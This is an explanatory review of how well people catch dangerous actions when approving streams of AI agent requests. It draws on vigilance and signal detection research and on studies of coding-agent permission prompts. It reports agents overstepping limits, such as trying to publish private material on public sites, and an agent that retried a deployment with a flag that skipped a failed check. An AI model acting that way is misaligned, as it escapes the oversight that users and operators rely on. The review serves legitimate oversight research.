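# Vigilance and contrast effects when people review streams of AI agent actions

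## What does a person approving AI agent actions have to decide?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose and carry out actions on a computer. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and sends its work to shared servers; other agents handle email, purchases or records. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many products pause the agent before it acts so that a person can allow or refuse the action. That person sees a long sequence of actions, nearly all of them harmless.

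Psychologists have long studied similar work in baggage screening, cancer screening and factory inspection. They worry about vigilance because people who watch for rare events tend to miss some of them, and certain conditions make this worse. They also worry about contrast, because people judge an item partly against the one they have just seen, so a mild offence may look even milder after a grave one. Whether either worry applies to agent approval depends on what the approver is deciding.

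### A day with a coding agent

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs or services. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file as examples. The model only writes the request, and separate software carries it out, so a check can be placed between them. Yan built such a check as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards each call, blocks it, or holds it for the user. An approval gate is a point where a call waits until a person allows or refuses it.

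Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked for approval by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Other designs send fewer actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person reviews the rest. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by making an automated classifier the default reviewer on several Claude Code plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

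Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a batch of bugs, and over the day 200 of its proposed actions go to a person for approval. The agent runs tests, installs packages, changes configuration files and occasionally pushes code, which means uploading it to a repository, a shared store on a server. Of these actions, 199 are harmless. The other is a push that would send the company's private code to a repository that anyone on the internet can read.

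Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, and its classifier now looks up whether that destination is public, private or trusted. A person who sees only the command has to already know what kind of destination it is or find out. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), agents add a new difficulty to the old problem of permission screens that nobody reads, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

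The example resembles real incidents. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that wrote a command to post a script on a similar site to share it for debugging. The company attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would have approved. Because the agent is trying to help, the action tends to look like sensible problem-solving.

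So the approver has to work out what the action will do, whether that fits the task, and how bad a wrong guess would be. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Respondents weighed scope, risk, fit with the task and the environment the agent was running in, but they also took shortcuts. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, 31.8% said they check the file the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and they probably overstated how carefully they read. A developer who looks only at the command would see a push like the others that day and approve it.

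### The user and the queue reviewer

The person approving an AI agent's actions can be the user who gave the agent its task, or an employee who reviews a queue of actions from many agents working for other people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a task layer, where people use an AI system to get something done, and an oversight layer, where assigned people watch for risks and step in. One person can fill both roles.

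The user of an agent usually fills both roles, and they conflict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes someone who must pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its consequences. Every refusal delays the user's work. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

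A queue reviewer has no bug to fix and loses little by rejecting an action, unless the employer counts items per hour. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. But the reviewer knows less about the project than the user does. Companies publish some of their code on purpose, and only someone who knows the project can tell whether this repository was supposed to be public. Consecutive items in a shared queue may also have nothing in common, whereas a user's items come from one task and often follow from each other.

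Findings about users may not hold for queue reviewers, or vice versa. Yan, Salerno and colleagues, and Anthropic all studied users, or people playing the part of users. Much of the older research is on baggage screeners and radiologists, who are closer to queue reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I.

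### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whoever the approver is, each decision ends in one of four ways.

| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Bad item (the push to the public repository) | Hit | Miss |
| Benign item (the other 199 actions) | False alarm | Correct approval |

A miss does more harm than a false alarm. A miss puts the code on the internet, and deleting it later does not remove the copies. A false alarm usually causes a delay while the agent tries another way or the developer explains. But the day has 199 chances for a false alarm and only one for a miss.

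In what follows, a bad item is one that the approver ought to refuse, given the task and the facts, whether or not those facts are on the screen. Yan counts an action as overreach when it falls outside the user's original request, but a user who sees such an action may decide that they want it. Some refusals also have nothing to do with harm, as when a developer prefers a different approach to the bug.

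Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory is a standard way of describing how people pick out a signal from noise. It is useful here mainly because it treats a reviewer's ability to tell bad actions from benign ones and their readiness to refuse as separate quantities.

The reviewer in effect places each action on a scale of how suspicious it looks. Benign actions form a bell curve towards the low end, though a few, such as a bulk deletion of temporary files, look alarming and fall in its upper tail. Bad actions form a second bell curve higher up the scale, and those in its lower tail look ordinary. The two curves overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere on the scale, refuses the actions above it and approves the rest.

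Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before refusing, a negative c that a little will do. If H is the share of bad items refused and F the share of benign items refused, and if both curves have the same spread, then

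d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

If the developer has a d′ of 2 and the line is at the midpoint, the chance of refusing the bad push is 84%, but 16% of benign actions are also refused, about 32 in the day. Few people would put up with that for long. Moving the line one standard deviation to the right reduces the false alarms to four or five, but it also lowers the chance of catching the push to 50%. The developer's ability to tell good actions from bad stays the same. Raising d′ requires more separation between the curves, which could come from a label on the request saying that the destination is public.

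A single accuracy figure mixes the two quantities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can change greatly while the other barely moves, using language models in place of human overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of the recommender's own checks, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors throughout. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its accuracy fell because it became more inclined to reject, with no loss in its ability to spot errors. The near-perfect hit rates are no guide to agent approval, because the evidence of each error was always in view, whereas a person approving a push may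 not be able to see its destination.

An approval rate is an even worse measure of a reviewer than accuracy. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Some have probably stopped reading the prompts, but the rate alone can't show that. On the 200-action day, it means 194 approvals and six refusals, and reviewers of very different quality can all produce those totals. The figures below are calculated from the bell curves, with the line placed in each case so that the expected number of refusals is six.

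| Sensitivity (d′) | Expected approval rate | Chance of refusing the bad push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (refuses at random) | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 97% | 19% |
| 2 | 97% | 53% |
| 3 | 97% | 85% |

A flawless reviewer would approve 99.5% of the actions that day, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. When bad actions are this rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of oversight. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which actions were bad and count how many of those were approved.

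### What might change from one item to the next

The distance between the curves and the position of the line can both shift during the day. Four influences could cause these shifts, and the example of the bad push can help distinguish them.

Time on task is how long the reviewer has been reviewing actions. The push might come up as action 10 or as action 190, with everything else equal. The vigilance decrement is psychologists' term for a decline in detection as time on task increases.

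Prevalence is the share of bad items in the whole queue, which is one in 200 here but could be 20 in 200. Low prevalence can affect a reviewer who started only five minutes ago, if they have learned from earlier days that bad items are rare.

The severity of the predecessor concerns only the item judged immediately before. The push might follow a routine test run or a flagrant item, one whose harm is obvious at a glance, such as a command to wipe the production database.

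Whether a reviewer has just seen a run of harmless items depends on the local order of the queue. If all 20 bad items in a 200-item queue arrive before lunch, prevalence over the day is 10%, but the afternoon reviewer sees only harmless actions. A coffee break would reset the reviewer's time on task, but the run of harmless actions would continue afterward.

In real queues, rarity, long runs of harmless items and elapsed time tend to occur together. A single bad item placed at random among 200 has about 100 harmless ones ahead of it on average, so a reviewer usually reaches it after a long run and a good deal of time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. People in the field call this approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. The survey answer cannot show whether hours of work, rarity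 or an unbroken string of harmless requests caused it. To separate these influences, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others constant.

After a reviewer refuses a flagrant action, the next item may well be the agent's next attempt at the same goal, in a form that looks more reasonable. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for another route. Anthropic records one that failed a check before a deployment and tried again with a flag that skipped the check. Bad items may therefore follow one another more often than they would by chance. Even at a prevalence of 10%, chance alone would put only about one bad item in ten directly after another.

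After the developer refuses the command to wipe the database, the push to the public repository may look mild by comparison, and the developer may let it through. This is a contrast effect. Alternatively, the scare may make the developer stricter, so that they refuse the push too. This is a carry-over effect, also called assimilation. Reviewers' decisions on benign actions that follow flagrant ones can help distinguish the two. Under contrast, everything looks milder, so reviewers should refuse fewer harmful actions (hits) and fewer benign ones (false alarms). Reviewers who have only become stricter should refuse more of both. If hits rise but false alarms do not, reviewers are probably reading more closely, and d′, which measures how well they tell harmful actions from benign ones, has gone up. No study found so far varies whether a flagrant agent action comes just before the one being judged,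 so for agents both predictions rest on analogy with other kinds of judgment.

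## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action?

In the largest experiment so far, people stopped about one dangerous action in seven. Anthropic reported it in August 2026, in the announcement that made its automated classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

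People refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800, the person alone stopped 6, both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

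People refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognize. Counting a command as stopped if either one refused it raises the share stopped from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

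Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the late commands were no harder than the early ones.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, or how often the classifier would have blocked them. This is a serious gap because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%, and because nobody can separate the testers' sensitivity from their criterion without knowing how often they refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, roughly the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. That would make them poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to refuse.

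Under the same assumption, growing reluctance to refuse could explain the whole decline from 17% to 5%. Sensitivity could stay at its early level of about 0.9 if refusals of harmless prompts fell from 3% to about 0.5%. Testers would then be no worse at recognizing danger late in the session, but they would need much stronger signs of it before refusing.

Part of the decline may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. A dangerous prompt can follow 50 others only in a long session, and people who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group may contain more hasty testers. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. It found that students who accepted a larger share of an AI tool's code suggestions failed planted attention checks far more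 often (a correlation of 0.73).

The testers also had no project of their own to protect. A tester who noticed a destructive command might have approved it anyway because the throwaway environment held nothing of value, and the vendor would have recorded a miss. A developer guarding an employer's code has more reason to stop the command. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text, but as paid developers in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog.

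Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, because people's poor performance supported the product change it was announcing. In October it said it would make the classifier the default in most of its Claude apps. Willison found the result for people easy to believe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

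Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. It had a language model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the classifier. This evidence avoids the problem of the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

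None of these objections makes it likely that the testers were good at catching dangerous commands, since even a hit rate several times higher would leave most of those commands approved. The 13.6% is best read as the hit rate for a single dangerous command that appears after a run of ordinary prompts, while the tester is busy with other work. Every tester had seen only ordinary prompts beforehand, so the experiment offers no evidence about how often people catch a dangerous command that follows a flagrant one.

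### What people approve in everyday use

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which set out the agent's proposed steps before it starts work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

The gap suggests that users are willing to push back on the agent. It can't show how many harmful actions they miss, because people also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, and sending a plan back takes little effort before work has begun. The people who ask for plans may also be the more careful users.

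A reviewer that examines every request can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from the coding agent Codex to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely. In one snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests (99%), yet it refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test set.

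The 97% approval rate for prompts also leaves out those that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The rules remove routine commands from the count, so the remaining prompts should be more questionable on average. But bypassing the checks removes the most impatient users, which should leave more careful reviewers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The difference between the 97% rate and the earlier 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code is therefore weak evidence that users have become less careful.

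Developers' own accounts are better evidence that many requests go unread. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 20.6% said they approve requests by default.

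In Wu and colleagues' sample, developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that chance could easily produce). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

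In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of developers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on dangerous requests looking dangerous at a glance.

### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

People did much better in Yan's experiment, also from August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 overreached, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

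- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on the actions that a language model passed to them. It passed on 10 of the 18, including all 7 overreaches.
- 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For each they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaches, those who had help from the model blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245). After statistical adjustment, the rate for standing rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than the rate for people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate for the model-assisted group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

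The rules seldom determined whether an action went ahead, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most of the overreaches therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said whether the assistant should ever do certain things on its own initiative. When an action they had answered "never" to later came up as a prompt, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

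The standing-rules group saw 10.9 prompts on average, yet approved 66.8% of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts make for more careful decisions. We can't tell why this happened from Yan's design. The two groups answered somewhat different prompts, because people with rules saw an overreach only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar in the original randomized sample, where the shortfall was 25.0 points.

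The 59.6% also needs a qualification, because not every overreach is harmful. Among people who judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought it helpful. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Excluding the airport call raises this group's blocking rate to about 68%.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

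The people in Yan's experiment who judged every action caught bad items at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Session length can explain only a little of this gap, because Anthropic's testers caught just 17% even early on. Three larger differences remain. Bad items made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study but only one prompt in each of Anthropic's sessions. Yan described every action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command. Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas permission prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during other tasks.

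An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows how much the second difference, legibility, can matter. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions by an agent, of which six broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers among four screens, 20 to each:

- a short description of the action;
- the description plus the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient;
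- all of this plus the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps;
- the same facts as the third screen, arranged around a statement of what the action would bring about.

The share of bad actions that people approved fell at each step, from 55.0% to 43.3%, 32.5% and 24.2%. Approval of benign actions also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the statement of consequences. Better information seems to have helped people tell the actions apart and made them readier to refuse. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, both calculated from the pooled rates. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points between the last two screens had an interval that included zero.

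The table shows these results alongside those from the other two experiments. The d′ values are approximate because they were calculated as if each group were a single reviewer.

| Reviewers and what they saw | Bad items | Bad items refused | Benign items refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers, a dangerous command during coding | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported | unknown |
| 34 people, everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
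| 20 volunteers, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| 20 volunteers, consequences stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |

The volunteers caught 45.0% of bad actions even with the short description, which often hid the fact that made an action bad. Anthropic's testers caught less than a third of that share, although the company describes the commands in its test as clearly dangerous. Poor legibility is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rarity and divided attention are the obvious other explanations, but no experiment on agents has varied either while holding the other constant. The researchers who ran the four-screen experiment warn that professional reviewers who rarely meet a violation may behave differently from their volunteers, and they call for studies that vary how often violations occur.

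Still, an action that looks "clearly dangerous" to a security engineer may not look that way to someone in the middle of a coding task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports show that some misses would have happened even if the user had read the prompt with full attention, but they don't measure how often such prompts lead to harm, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

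### When people check and still miss

Other experiments have studied people who supervise an agent without a stream of permission prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 people working with a compromised agent noticed anything wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people watched recordings of an agent using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

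*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people miss problems. In this laboratory study, 36 people each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. In another two, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct. Participants judged finished work, so they had more time and more to examine than people responding to a permission prompt.

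Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so most of those who failed had done extra checking. In 23 cases that checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it without seeing what it meant. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, so an approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether the approval was sound.

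This experiment also comes closest to testing how a flagrant action affects people's review of the next one. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people check more closely, and that a single success may undo the effect. If so, this is a short-lived carry-over effect, the opposite of what contrast predicts.

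The evidence for this is weak. Only six people contributed to the group of 11, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But across the whole experiment, people fixed about four in ten silent defects whether they saw the visible failure before or after them. A visible failure also differs from a flagrant action, such as an attempt to wipe a production database. The failure shows that the agent can make mistakes, whereas the flagrant action gives the reviewer a much more serious act to compare the next one with.

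## Does detection get worse the longer a person reviews?

Detection usually gets worse over time in laboratory experiments, often within half an hour. Studies of radiologists and baggage screeners at work find much less decline, and sometimes none. Approving an agent's actions is more like their work than like the classic laboratory task, so the laboratory results may not predict well what happens over a day of permission prompts.

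### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar operators searching for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as a watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, traces the study of vigilance to the Royal Air Force's request that the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigate the problem.

Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. About 1% of the movements therefore required a response, the same order of magnitude as one bad push among 200 actions.

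Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. In later experiments with many other tasks, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. These are group averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve.

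Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored detection completely. Some participants were waiting for a telephone message while they watched. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Others had a second display showing an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement did, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) summarize Mackworth's results the same way in *The vigilance decrement*.

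### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

The decline tends to be steeper when items arrive quickly, when the signal is faint or brief, and when people have to compare each item with a standard they remember. In a 1979 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Raja Parasuraman varied speed and the demand on memory separately. Listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound. The others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness.

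Hits and false alarms fell over time in all four groups, which is consistent with listeners adopting a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only among listeners who had both the fast rate and the memory task.

A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses could be artifacts. If an observer who already makes almost no false alarms adopts a stricter criterion, hits fall but false alarms have almost no room to fall, so the usual calculation can show a loss of sensitivity when only the criterion has changed.

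To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, with some animals without four legs included as lures. When they analyzed only the targets and lures, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur, but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of sensitivity as one. More recent work adds a third component, lapses, in which the person briefly stops attending at all.

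For agent approval, this research points mainly to a stricter criterion. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained about a prompt every ten seconds, which is well below even Parasuraman's slow rate. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Approval does load memory, though, because the approver has to compare each action with what they asked the agent to do. Thomson's problem also applies to measuring sensitivity from approval records, since users refuse only 3% of prompts.

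One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this account. If it is right, part of what looks like fatigue is a reasonable adjustment to the evidence, although it still causes misses.

### Exhaustion, boredom and better things to do

Hemmerich and colleagues review theories of why performance falls. The oldest dispute is over whether monitoring is too demanding or not demanding enough.

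On the first view, watching for something that may never come is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This explains why a rest helps and why lack of sleep makes the decline worse. In several experiments, more demanding tasks also produced steeper declines.

But people sometimes do worse on an easy monitoring task alone than when they also have a second task, which is hard to explain by exhaustion. Another explanation is that monotonous work gives people too little to think about, so their minds wander. People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and they perform better when tasks are more varied or engaging. Both explanations could be partly right. In one experiment, performance fell over time under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, although this result does not always replicate.

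Opportunity-cost theories assume that a person's capacity stays the same, but that the task can seem more or less worthwhile compared with whatever else the person could be doing. People may make this comparison without noticing. These theories explain why a reward can improve performance, at least briefly, in someone who had seemed worn out.

They also fit the user of a coding agent particularly well. Mackworth's participants had little else to do, but a developer facing a permission prompt has a bug to fix, and careful reading delays the fix. On this account, the developer could still read the fiftieth prompt properly, and would if it seemed worth the time, whereas an exhausted reviewer would struggle even with a good reason to try.

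### Does the laboratory cause the decline?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the vigilance decrement themselves by giving a dull monitoring task to people who have no reason to care about it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also become worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic conditions, and that similar declines appear in surveillance and military monitoring. They agree that laboratory tasks lack the consequences of many jobs and the control over pace that those jobs allow.

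Radiology offers a comparison. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analyzed six laboratory studies in which qualified readers examined sets of images. The share of abnormal cases the readers caught fell by 41 percentage points over a set of 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over a set of 100 chest X-rays. It rose by 15 points in short sessions of 27 mammograms.

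The large fall came in a study where the scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult case. The fixed speed may have contributed, but the studies also differed in their images and readers. About half of the cases in the CT and X-ray studies were abnormal, a far higher share than a radiologist would see in screening.

### More than a million mammograms

The largest study of professionals at work followed 360 experts in the English breast-screening program. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used time stamps on decisions about more than a million women to see what changed as the experts worked without a break, defined as 20 minutes without a decision. About 1% of the women had cancer, making it about as rare as Mackworth's skips.

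Cancer detection did not decline significantly over 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. As they went on, the readers worked faster and recalled fewer women for further tests.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

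Most of the recalls that disappeared were false alarms. The researchers attribute this to readers adopting a stricter criterion while their sensitivity stayed about the same. At the start of a session, readers were recalling women with very slight signs of abnormality, so they could become stricter without missing noticeably more cancers.

Differences between the cases probably don't explain the pattern, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went. The data don't rule out a modest loss of detection, however. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, that interval runs from about 21% lower odds to 3% higher.

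A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review found a small decline in detection. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The researchers could not count missed cancers, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later. Still, a stricter criterion for flagging cases would produce both declines, and Norwegian readers may have been less able to become stricter without missing cancers.

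### Radar rooms and airports

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only three other studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, two of them on radar. The first, the 1944 wartime report, found that detection dropped after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. It gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators. The second mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic data for 16 operators and found no decline.

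The third study took place at an international airport. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), X-ray screeners worked for four months either in the usual 20-minute sessions or in sessions of up to 60 minutes that they could end when they chose. The system added images of fake threats to the baggage X-rays, as airports routinely do. The study found no clear difference in the share of fake threats each group detected, but with only 22 screeners, it could have missed a moderate one.

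Screeners showed little sign of a decline over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but a decline did appear when the rate was high. This agrees with the laboratory finding that the decrement is worse when items arrive quickly. Screeners who could decide when to stop also reported feeling more engaged.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar result under simulated conditions. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional screeners inspected cabin baggage images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group or differ between them. The screeners' readiness to call a bag suspicious did change, but near the beginning of the task.

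### Breaks and session limits

As of September 2023, an EU rule let airport screeners review X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, after which they had to take a ten-minute break or switch to another task, according to CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research organization. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger call the limit a precaution without clear evidence behind it. After the field study, CASRA suggested that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. CASRA's chairman co-wrote the study.

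In the English mammography data, readers became more willing to recall women again after a pause of at least 20 minutes, and more willing still after a night away from the screen. They did not find more cancers as a result, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise against forced breaks and recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the reader chooses.

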